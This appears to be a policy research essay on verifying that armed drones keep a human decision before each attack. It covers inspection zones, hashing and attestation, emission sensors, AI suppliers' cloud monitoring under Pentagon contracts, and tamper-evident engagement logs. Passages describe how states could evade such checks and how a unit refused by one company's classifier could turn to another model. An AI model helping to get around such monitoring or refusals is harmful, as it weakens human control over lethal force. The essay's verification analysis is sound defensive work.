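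Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's inner workings in terms people can understand, but they judge it too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even a mature version would not be enough, because the step that waits for approval may well be ordinary code outside the network. Inspectors could fully understand how a drone recognizes tanks without learning whether a person must approve before it fires.

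The neutron test also needed the owner's cooperation, since inspectors had to stand next to the missile. SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty signed in 1979, relied on each side's own satellites and other means of observation. It limited heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union also used some bomber airframes as tankers and patrol aircraft. To keep these out of the count, the treaty used "functionally related observable differences," visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a bomber's mission. The absence of a bomb bay would qualify, but white paint on a tanker would not, because a white aircraft can still drop bombs.

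### Could a drone have a visible difference?

For an uncrewed weapon, the equivalent would be an externally visible feature that prevents the weapon from attacking without a person. An antenna is visible, but it shows only that the drone can receive orders, not that it waits for them. The same is true of the fibre-optic cable that some drones trail to avoid jamming. Leaving out the computer that recognizes targets would make a functional difference, but satellite images would not show what is inside the airframe, and a mechanic could fit an add-on module later. An electrical lock that keeps the firing circuit open until a command arrives might work very well, but inspectors would have to open the drone to find it.

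The absence of any weapon best meets the SALT II test. Altmann would ideally ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Scharre and Lamberth similarly suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could prohibit all small armed drones, however autonomous, just as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

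This would mean giving up every remotely operated weapon in the banned class, including those with an adequate human decision point. Altmann concedes that it is too late for a complete ban, since around 40 countries have armed drones and won't give them up soon. The approach looks no more promising for small drones. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones, by Kallenborn's account, and a quadcopter packed with explosives has no bomb bay to look for. A visible difference therefore seems possible for a few large aircraft at most, and only if states agree to disarm them.

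### Signs in how a weapon behaves

Even if autonomous and human-controlled weapons look the same, a rival can watch what they do. Speed is the most obvious sign. Altmann and Kallenborn both suggest that a reaction too fast for a human could indicate autonomy. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and examining a target takes much longer. The radio link adds more delay.

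To judge from the speed of a strike whether a person approved it, an observer needs to know when the target first appeared. If a drone dives at a parked truck, its operator may have been studying the truck for ten minutes. A truck that has just driven out of a tunnel is a better test, because nobody could have approved it by sight while it was inside. If the drone strikes it within a second, either the software chose the truck or somebody had approved it before it entered the tunnel. A quick turn towards the truck is weaker evidence, since software may steer the camera and the aircraft while a person still decides whether to attack.

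A state could defeat a reaction-time test by making its software wait a few seconds before each attack. But Altmann thinks faster reaction is probably the strongest military motive for autonomy, so the state would lose part of what it wanted by adding the delay. The test is therefore most useful for detecting violations that would bring a large advantage in a fast battle.

The number of separate attacks is a second clue. Altmann proposes looking for a swarm that divides into more independent groups than operators could plausibly direct. The number of groups matters more than the number of drones, because one approval can cover an attack by many drones on a defined group of targets. Suppose 40 groups attack 40 separate targets within a minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds to examine and approve each attack. That is 800 seconds of work, which 14 operators could finish within the minute,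 and a large army can easily find 14 operators. CSIS reports that a single Russian volunteer network has trained thousands of people in drone courses. The clue is strong evidence that people aren't approving each attack only when the attacks are so many and so close together that approving them would take an implausible number of operators.

Kallenborn mentions another innocent explanation, that the drones may all be following programmed GPS routes. A mass attack on fixed points could have had a human decision point for every target if people chose each one before launch. Drones that change course in response to events are harder to explain by programmed routes.

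A weapon's behaviour can also be evidence of human control. The manufacturer of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said it had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested that AI was guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like direct control by an operator. But a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end of an attack. Both accounts concern who steered the weapon after somebody had chosen the target. A person may approve an attack and leave the steering to software, so neither account settles whether there was a human decision point.

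### What a captured drone can show

When drones crash, the other side collects the wreckage, and Kallenborn's essay argues that investigators should use it to check compliance. They may recover flight logs, images and video, trace the components, and work out how the hardware and software fit together. The essay is based on *Sherlock Drone*, an article by Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta in the RUSI Journal.

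Kallenborn treats a drone's lack of any means to receive remote input as strong evidence that it operated autonomously, and the lack of a specialized AI chip as strong evidence that it could not have. Finding an AI chip proves little, because a drone may use one to process video for an operator.

| | Computer able to recognize targets | No such computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Working receiver** | Could attack in either mode, so the hardware does not settle the matter | Probably remotely operated, unless it homes on a simple signal |
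| **No receiver** | Probably autonomous, unless people chose the particular target before launch | Flies to a preset point or homes on a simple signal |

A weapon without a receiver may still strike a target that a person chose. For example, a missile that flies to a bunker's coordinates needs no receiver, and an officer may have spent days deciding to attack that bunker. Kallenborn's inference from a missing AI chip also seems too strong. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy find radars by homing on their transmissions, which does not require a modern AI chip, and Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A missing chip makes it unlikely that a drone can pick out vehicles in video, but it does not rule out every way of choosing a target.

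Investigators may not get that far, because military drones can encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and forensic laboratories lack the reference copies of military software that they often have for commercial drones. Wreckage is also a biased sample, because it comes only from drones that crashed or were shot down. Very little of it exists in peacetime, when a rival would most like to know what the fleet will do when a war starts.

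### Orders, manuals and training

An intercepted order to switch a brigade's drones to autonomous attack would be better evidence than anything in the wreckage, because it would show what the commander intended. But it would be hard to use, because a government that publishes an intercept may reveal how it was listening, and if it withholds the recording, other states have only its word. Failure to intercept such an order is almost no evidence that it wasn't given.

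Manuals and training are harder to conceal on a large scale than orders are. Kallenborn points out that an armed force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, organization, training and supply. A commander can change an order overnight, but teaching thousands of crews to use a new mode takes longer, and some of them will talk. For its study of Russian drones, CSIS monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some closed or semi-closed, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers. The premise about secret orders is therefore weaker for a whole army than for a single unit.

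This evidence establishes preparation, and sometimes only ambition. CSIS found that the Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted drone swarms since 2021, but that there was no public evidence it had fielded one. A manual that requires an operator's approval is also inconclusive, because crews may ignore it. Training is most informative when it covers a skill that only one mode requires, such as marking out an area where a drone may choose its own targets.

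### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, became famous as possibly the first autonomous weapon to attack people. The claim rests on a few lines in a report by a panel of experts on Libya (United Nations, 2021). The panel described how forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated in 2020 after an offensive by the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli. It wrote that convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

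This wording establishes less than the headlines suggested. The "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the convoys, and "programmed to attack" describes what the drones could do. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the panel did not specify whether the drones had killed anyone. An article from The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its online casebook, makes the same point, but also reports that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. The panel used those words about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, so they are not evidence that an autonomous drone killed people.

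The other evidence is also inconclusive. The Kargu-2 can fly under manual control or autonomously (KPBS, 2021), so investigators could identify the model from wreckage but not the mode its operators had used. According to Kallenborn, Turkey's head of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed Turkey among the states that had not answered its enquiries about arms supplies or had answered without detail. An investigator would need data from the drones or the control stations to establish what happened, and their owners had no obligation to hand it over.

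The Turkish official's acknowledgement may matter more than the denial. If the Kargu-2 can do what the panel described, it fails the necessity condition for a human decision point, even if a person approved every attack in Libya.

### The V2U in Ukraine

Investigators have had much more evidence about the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service published a list of the drone's parts. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), these included an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to analyse video on board. The service assumed that the drone navigated by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. But it also found a modem with a Ukrainian mobile operator's SIM card, which allowed a pilot to fly the drone over the mobile network. A drone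 with both parts could have attacked either on its own or under a pilot's control.

CSIS reports that later V2Us, intercepted in October and November 2025, had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have approved a target after launch. The drones reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available image-recognition network, and CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The main alternative explanation is that crews chose a particular target before launch and the drone used its recognition software only to find it. The code that connects recognition to attack could show which happened, if investigators can read it.

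CSIS also cites the drones' behaviour, which is weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose the targets themselves. But V2Us recovered over the following two months still had modems, so operators may have been able to redirect the group. CSIS says it cannot confirm a suggestion that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings.

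Retellings of a teardown report can also introduce errors. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists a "radio relay" among the parts, while Ukrainska Pravda lists an electromagnetic relay, a kind of switch. If these are the same component, a reader of the first account might mistake it for a communication link.

Almost all of the physical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in the result. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no source had independently confirmed Ukraine's classification of the V2U. A captor could remove a modem before photographing the wreckage. There is no sign that Ukraine did so, and its disclosure of the modem in June counts in its favour. Still, a treaty body would want its own experts, or an independent group such as Conflict Armament Research, to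 examine drones whose handling since capture had been documented.

The V2U is still the strongest of these cases because the later version could recognize targets and gave a person no way to intervene. The change was also easy to identify. Russia removed the modem, which left Ukraine with no control signal to jam, and made no effort to disguise the removal. A state that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could leave a disconnected modem in place, and investigators would have to examine the wiring and software to discover that it did nothing.

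## Inspecting software and monitoring it in use

Investigators can take apart a captured drone without anyone's permission, but treaty inspectors would need the owner's consent, and the owner would want to show them as little of the software as possible. Mittelsteadt tried to work out how little of it inspectors might need to see.

### Inspecting only the parts that fire

Many experts assume that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's code, because any part they skipped could hide a program that fires it. Even if an armed force allowed that, the inspectors would face an enormous amount of code, some of it produced by machine learning and close to indecipherable. Mittelsteadt replies that a drone is a collection of subsystems, many with their own software, and that only a few of them have anything to do with using force. The proposed inspection has four steps:

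1. The parties agree which function a person must control (here, releasing the weapon) and which subsystems carry it out.
2. Those subsystems become "verification zones", whose code and hardware the inspectors may examine.
3. Everything else becomes a "quarantine zone". Inspectors do not look inside it and simply assume that it contains AI.
4. Inspectors trace where the instructions entering the verification zone come from. If they come only from a human, through parts the inspectors have examined, the weapon passes. If an instruction to fire can come from a quarantine zone, it fails.

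The third step is clever because inspectors never have to find or understand the AI. The owner can keep its target-recognition software secret if it accepts that inspectors will assume the worst about it.

An owner can design a drone to pass inspection, most simply by leaving out any physical connection between the weapon and the quarantined parts. If the two must be connected, Mittelsteadt suggests a "verification checkpoint", a piece of software at the entrance to the verification zone that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources. It might let an AI send target coordinates but block its instruction to fire. Since every instruction has to go through the checkpoint, inspectors can concentrate on one fairly short program.

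### Tracing the command through a drone

Take a drone that carries a missile and has four modules:

| Module | What it does | Zone | What the checkpoint accepts from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Flies the aircraft | Quarantine | Nothing |
| Targeting | Finds and tracks vehicles in the video | Quarantine | Target coordinates |
| Radio | Receives the operator's orders | Verification | Orders to fire |
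| Weapon release | Launches the missile | Verification | Not applicable, since the checkpoint guards this module |

Inspectors start at the missile and work backwards. The release module launches the missile only when an order comes through the checkpoint, which accepts launch orders only from the radio. The radio's code relays messages from the ground station and cannot generate an order itself. The software on the aircraft, at least, cannot fire the missile without an order from the ground station.

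The trace fails if the radio goes into quarantine. The radio's owner may well insist on quarantine, because military radios contain secret encryption and defences against jamming. Every order to fire would then come out of a zone that might contain AI, so the inspectors would have to fail the drone even if a person had sent each order. One remedy is for the operator's console to sign each order digitally and for the checkpoint to verify the signature, so that the radio could not forge an order.

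The trace also has to continue past the antenna to the operator's console, because a program on the ground could be sending the orders. The console therefore has to be a verification zone as well.

A third failure is harder to fix. Suppose an operator approves an attack on one truck, and the targeting module then sends the coordinates of another. Software has chosen the target, even though a person gave the order to fire. If the approved truck is moving, the checkpoint cannot require an exact match with the approved coordinates, because at 54 km/h the truck covers 60 metres in four seconds. A checkpoint that allows for 60 metres of movement would also accept the next truck in a convoy if the trucks are 50 metres apart. To rule out a switch, inspectors would have to examine the tracking software, which is among the things the owner most wants to hide.

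Many attack drones have no weapon-release module because the drone itself is the weapon. The Russian Molniya attacks by flying into its target, so its steering code does what a missile launcher does on a larger aircraft. Inspectors could put the checkpoint at the circuit that arms the warhead, so that the drone could not explode until an order arrived. That would be a real human decision point if the drone then stayed on the approved target, but once the warhead is armed, only the quarantined software determines what the drone hits.

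Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide up this way, and expects states to introduce zones gradually as they design new weapons. Opening the zones also creates a security risk, because what an inspector learns about how a drone accepts orders would be useful to a hacker. States could limit the damage by keeping their most secret technology out of the parts they expect to open.

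A successful software trace can establish that a weapon cannot attack without a person's decision, which no record of past attacks can establish. The trace does not test whether the person had the time or information to decide, so a drone would pass even if its operator approved 1,400 attacks in a shift.

For states that refuse to show any code, Mittelsteadt suggests a cruder inspection, opening the release subsystem to look for specialized AI chips. Mittelsteadt recommends this only as a "first pass" because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially the modest kind a small drone needs.

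### Hashes as seals

Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors use hashes to detect software changes made after a visit. They could hash either the verification zone's code alone or the whole system's code.

Inspectors would not have to check every drone. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and has secretly altered 100. Inspectors who check 30 at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the army has altered only ten, their chance falls to about 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore best at catching violations large enough to matter militarily, which suits Nitze's standard as long as the inspections take place before a war starts.

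Getting a hash of the code that the drone actually runs is harder. If the drone calculates the hash itself, altered software can return the original software's hash. Inspectors could read the drone's memory with their own equipment, but this would expose the secret code unless an information barrier showed them only the hash. The hash also has to cover settings and trained neural networks, since changing one setting may be enough for a drone to start attacking by itself.

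The main practical weakness of sealing software is that legitimate updates break the seal. If an army changes its drones' software every week to cope with new jamming, inspectors would have to examine a new version every week. Verification zones help because inspectors could seal only the release module, which should rarely need to change, and leave the owner free to update navigation and targeting.

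Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result. In war, a broadcast would help the enemy find the drone, though the device could store its results and send them after landing. Mittelsteadt calls the device "theoretical" and reports no trial of hashing as a treaty seal on a weapon. An alternative is to give inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still runs but nobody can read. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that an attacker could undo the best scrambling of the time in about a day.

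### Remote attestation

Remote attestation guards against a drone returning a false hash. A protected part of the processor, which the rest of the software cannot access, hashes the software and signs the result. Cloud companies already sell this to customers who want to know what is running on a remote computer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. The checker sends the distant computer a fresh challenge, such as a random number. The processor hashes the program as it starts and signs a report containing the hash and the challenge, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The checker then verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The fresh challenge stops the owner from replaying an old report. A good report is evidence that the approved software was present at launch,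 but it will not reveal new code that gets in later through a flaw in that software.

The procedure works only if the chip cannot be made to sign a false report. *TrustMee* (2026), which proposes a way to check the signed reports, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for a bank renting a server but much less safe for a drone, because the party with a motive to cheat owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory. Researchers are still studying physical attacks on protected processors in the cloud, which are the subject of *TEE Anchor* (2026).

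*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms that governments might use to control AI. Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access is "substantial" but narrowing, and that closing it needs further research and development. Intel's early protected processors were repeatedly breached through side channels and induced faults. Ansari also warns against assuming that protection designed for data centres will hold up in small embedded devices, where systematic testing keeps finding flaws. A drone's computer is much closer to an embedded device than to a data centre. Ansari advises aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

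The signature is also only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. A Russian inspector checking an American drone might have to trust that an American chip company had not given the Pentagon a copy of the signing key. States could perhaps design and build a chip together, but each would then have to install a chip partly made by a rival in its own weapons.

Most recent work on checking AI agreements concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a way to account for all large-scale AI computing. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states add special hardware to many of their data-centre chips and use it to show one another that they are following agreed rules. States, rather than the hardware, enforce the rules by retaliating against any state that fails to show compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International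 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

Schemes for verifying AI training in data centres transfer poorly to weapons. Inspectors can account for the training of a large AI model because it takes so many chips and so much electricity. A weapon needs almost no computing to wait for a person's approval, and even less to skip that step. Attestation itself might transfer, but the data-centre proposals provide no experience with drones, which crash, lose their communication links and are in their owner's possession most of the time.

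### Listening to the electronics

Computers give off faint radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, whose pattern depends on the code they are running. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to a drone that has passed inspection. The sensor would first learn the patterns that the approved software produces, then alert inspectors to any unfamiliar one. It would not need access to the code, and the signals from a busy computer are usually too garbled for anyone to reconstruct an algorithm from them. Inspectors would know only that something had changed, and would return to inspect the drone.

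Some experimental support comes from DARPA-funded research, cited by Mittelsteadt, in which nearly the same method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. But the sensor for treaty use is again "theoretical", and the research did not test whether a weapon waits for a person. Emissions also drift as circuits wear out, and power lines or jamming equipment can distort them. False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors. If each sensor raised one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours, 500 drones that each flew 20 hours a month would produce about ten a month.

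Timing is a bigger problem. An autonomous attack routine emits no signal until it runs, so an army could install one in peacetime and leave it dormant. The sensor might then detect it only when war begins, during the attack that the inspectors wanted to prevent. The method also requires the owner to leave a gap in the drone's shielding, but armed forces shield their electronics partly to stop foreigners from picking up their emissions.

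### The supplier as inspector

A company that supplies AI to an armed force may be able to monitor how it is used, particularly if the company runs the software on servers it controls. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, so users reach them over a network, and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that the military respects its limits. Its tools include classifiers, which sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden kinds.

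The published clause on weapons begins, "The AI System will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but it then restricts the ban to "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack.

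OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limits. But the only dated reference in the published wording is to the 2023 directive, in a sentence about testing, and the wording on human control is undated. Unpublished parts of the contract may resolve this, but outsiders cannot tell.

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, published soon after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, objected that the company had released only a few passages of the contract and asked the public to trust it. OpenAI had not explained what was in its "safety stack" or how its staff could oversee a department with more than two million service members. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told the outlet that only releasing the contract would clear matters up. The Intercept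 is in a copyright lawsuit with OpenAI, which it discloses in its articles, but its objection does not depend on its motives. Nobody independent of both OpenAI and the Pentagon has published a check of these safeguards.

The Intercept later sued for the papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the OpenAI amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The released papers for Google and Elon Musk's company xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks, which might include one.

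*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely refuse a military request. OpenAI says the document was a draft it rejected, and the Pentagon denies that any active contract contains the phrase. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The passage under the same heading in the February amendment is also blacked out.

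### What a cloud supplier can see of an attack

A supplier that runs the model can, in principle, see each request, the answer, the account that sent it and the time. In practice, the contract determines how much it sees. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, describes an earlier deployment in which Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries and its classifiers could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis. It was unclear whether the contract guaranteed this access or the military merely allowed it.

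The supplier can't see how an answer is used after it leaves its servers. Suppose the model receives a request to rank twelve vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. An analyst might have written the request for tomorrow's briefing, or a program might have generated it and might pass the top three results straight to a group of drones. The text could be identical in both cases, in which case the classifier couldn't distinguish them. The supplier also can't see whether an officer examined the ranking, what other evidence the officer had, or whether anything was attacked.

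According to The Intercept, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know.

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement rules out by allowing only cloud deployment. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when jamming cuts its link, but less so for a drone with a good connection or a missile aimed at a building. In those cases, a model in a distant data centre could pick the target, and other software could send the coordinates to the weapon.

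Attestation could let a supplier prove part of what it now asserts. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a way to show that a specific safety program ran when a model produced a given answer. To check the proof, a person needs the program's code, the request and the answer. A legislator with the right clearance might have all three, but the public would not. A valid proof would show only that the program ran, not that it judged the request correctly.

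### Later changes to the agreement

The additions OpenAI announced on 2 March 2026 concerned domestic surveillance and use by intelligence agencies, not weapons. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) restated the weapons limit without the February condition, as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described that limit as in force on 26 November.

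The principles that OpenAI published alongside the July post are looser than this summary suggests. They require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and the area, but not "a human decision on every discrete system action". A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits might satisfy the principles, even though it would have an activation but no human decision point under the definition used here. The principles do not rule out targeting work, but they call for closer scrutiny of it. Under the principles, OpenAI's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with February's promise of independent verification.

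OpenAI concedes in the same document that it is not the right institution to oversee governments. In August it launched an initiative to help public oversight bodies do so, announced in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). This is probably more promising than relying on suppliers, because a supplier has a financial stake in the customer it would be inspecting, a conflict that the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds across the industry. A supplier's main sanction is to end the contract, and one that stands up to the Pentagon can lose government business. After Anthropic refused to deploy on classified networks without bans on autonomous weapons and domestic spying, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated it a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned the decision about five months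 later.

OpenAI's checks also cover only its own models. In May the Pentagon announced deals to bring AI from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX onto its classified networks, as Setty reported in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (2026). If OpenAI's classifier refuses a request, the unit that sent it may be able to try another company's model.

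## Tamper-evident engagement logs

Gubrud and Altmann propose leaving a weapon's software closed and checking afterwards what the weapon did. Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that it may well be possible to verify in this way that an accountable person decided on each use of force. The owner then has to produce evidence that a person was present, so inspectors don't have to prove that there is no hidden program.

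The engagement log records what the operator saw and ordered and what the weapon did. If the log stays in its owner's hands, it is weak evidence to a rival who can't tell whether somebody has changed it. The scheme is meant to make the log tamper-evident, so that altering or deleting a record later leaves a trace.

### How the scheme works

Gubrud and Altmann sketched the scheme in 2013, and Altmann restated it with some changes in 2024. It requires a record at each end of the radio link. The console record is the one described earlier, of the screen, hands, commands and identity codes. The codes might be stored in physical keys that the operator and commander must guard at all times, and the weapon would not work without these keys. The record covers a short period, which in Altmann's version runs from just before the operator selects the target to shortly after the order to attack.

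A device on the weapon detects a missile launch or the firing of a gun, either with its own sensor or from a signal the weapon supplies. The weapon also stores its own data from the attack until its owner downloads them.

The state keeps both full records, one at the console and one on the weapon, in what Altmann calls black boxes. Next to each is a "glass box", so called because its hardware and software designs are public. The glass box computes a hash of the record and stores it with a time stamp. The stamp at the console records when the order was given, and the one on the weapon records when it fired. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time stamp together a "use of force identifier".

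Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its identifier over the weapon's ordinary radio link to the glass box on the weapon, which stores a copy. The copy is evidence that this weapon was in contact with this console at the time.

The treaty body keeps a register of all remotely operated weapons. Its inspectors visit periodically to check that the glass boxes are working and properly installed, and to copy the identifiers. Altmann adds a faster method, in which consoles send their identifiers to a national server and the treaty body downloads them over a secure channel. If someone stole the whole collection, the time stamps would show how many attacks a force had made and when. The 2013 paper's claim that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish" is therefore true only of the hashes.

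Later, the treaty body asks for the full record of a particular attack. The 2013 version of the proposal allowed this only when the body had enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. Gubrud suggested a possible quota of random checks in 2014, and Altmann's version allows both. Altmann expects the request to come months after the attack, when the record is no longer useful to an enemy, but probably not much more than a year after it. The state hands over the file, and the treaty body hashes it and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

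### One attack and three possible records

Suppose an operator attacks a truck with a missile from a drone, over a link that takes 0.7 seconds to carry a message.

- 14:07:12.4: The truck appears on the operator's screen.
- 14:07:31.8: The operator selects the truck.
- 14:07:38.2: The operator orders the attack, and the console's glass box notes the time.
- 14:07:38.9: The missile leaves the drone, and the drone's glass box notes the time.
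- 14:07:40.2: The console closes its record, and its glass box starts to compute the hash.
- 14:07:41.1: The drone's glass box receives the console's identifier and stores it.

The console's hash in this example is 7c41, though a real hash commonly has 64 characters. Inspectors collect the identifiers three weeks later, and the treaty body asks for the console record after eight months. The table shows what the treaty body would find in three cases.

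| | Compliant | Edited afterwards | Fired too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the order | 14:07:38.2 | 14:07:38.2 | 14:07:38.2 |
| Time of the launch | 14:07:38.9 | 14:07:38.9 | 14:07:37.5 |
| Hash that the treaty body holds | 7c41 | 7c41 | 7c41 |
| Hash of the file that the state hands over | 7c41 | e5d2 | 7c41 |
| Result | Passes | Somebody or something changed the file | The order cannot have caused the launch |

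The compliant record also shows that the truck was on the screen for 25.8 seconds before the order. It doesn't show how the operator interpreted the picture, so the approval may still have been a formality.

In the edited case, an officer has cut four seconds in which a bus pulled up beside the truck. The treaty body can tell that the file has changed but not how, and a damaged disk would produce the same mismatch. The state can clear itself only by finding an intact copy.

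In the third case, nobody has altered the record and the operator did order the attack, but the drone had fired 0.7 seconds before the order. This check would catch a malfunction or a careless violation. It is much less likely to catch a deliberate one, because a state that wanted to hide an autonomous attack could have a program send the order from the console just before the drone fired.

### Catching deleted records

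Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes store each identifier separately. If a state deletes the video of an attack, the identifier remains, but the state can't produce the matching file. If someone also deletes the identifier from the glass box, the remaining identifiers show no sign of the deletion. The copy on the weapon may expose it, unless the same people have also gained access to that copy.

A hash chain makes this kind of deletion visible. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, two researchers at the American telephone laboratory Bellcore, proposed the method in 1991 for proving the dates of documents. The computer calculates each new hash from the new record and the previous hash together. If *r*ₙ is the record of attack number *n* and *H* is the hash function, then

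*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose a console logs five attacks, and the treaty body collects the last hash, *h*₅. If the state then deletes the third entry and its hash, the fourth hash no longer fits, because the computer calculated it from *h*₃. The state can recalculate the fourth and fifth hashes without the missing attack, but the new *h*₅ will differ from the one the treaty body holds. With that one short code, the treaty body can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry or to the order of the entries.

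Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used this method commercially since 1995. In 2018 Surety was still publishing its current hash in The New York Times, so changing it would have meant altering newspapers in libraries around the world.

Checking one old record in a chain can take a lot of work, because the checker has to follow every link from that record to a hash it trusts. After a million attacks, there could be nearly a million links. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) reduced this work by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had already used for another purpose.

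Take eight attacks. The computer hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and hashes each pair. That leaves four hashes. It pairs those to get two, and pairs the two to get a single hash called the root, which goes to the treaty body. To prove later that attack 3 was in the tree, the state hands over the record of attack 3 and three hashes:

1. The treaty body hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of attack 4, which gives the hash for attacks 3 and 4.
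2. It combines that with the hash for attacks 1 and 2, which gives the hash for attacks 1 to 4.
3. It combines that with the hash for attacks 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root the treaty body already holds, record 3 was in the tree when the state handed over the root, and nobody has altered it since. The treaty body learns nothing about the other seven attacks from this check.

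Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to a proof. A proof for one of eight records needs three hashes, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a proof for one of a million needs about 20, because 20 doublings make 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, a common length, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, less than a page of text. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million computer events, proving that one event was in the log could take 800 megabytes with a chain but took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

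A state could still build a new tree each month and leave out an attack that has become awkward. To expose this, Crosby and Wallach require a second kind of proof whenever the log grows. The record keeper supplies a few hashes from which the auditor can rebuild both the old root and the new one. This works only if every record in the old tree is still in its place in the new one. An auditor who has last month's root can therefore confirm, without looking at any records, that nothing from last month has disappeared.

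Auditors should also compare roots, since a dishonest record keeper could maintain two logs and show them to different auditors. Publishing the root, as Surety does, prevents this.

None of this protects an entry until an outsider holds an identifier or root that covers it. Crosby and Wallach write that if a record keeper knows nobody will audit a new entry, tampering with it will go undiscovered. If inspectors collect identifiers twice a year, a state that can break into its glass boxes has up to six months to rewrite the record. Altmann's downloads from a national server would shorten that period. A state could shorten it further by publishing one root a day, which would not reveal how many attacks it covered.

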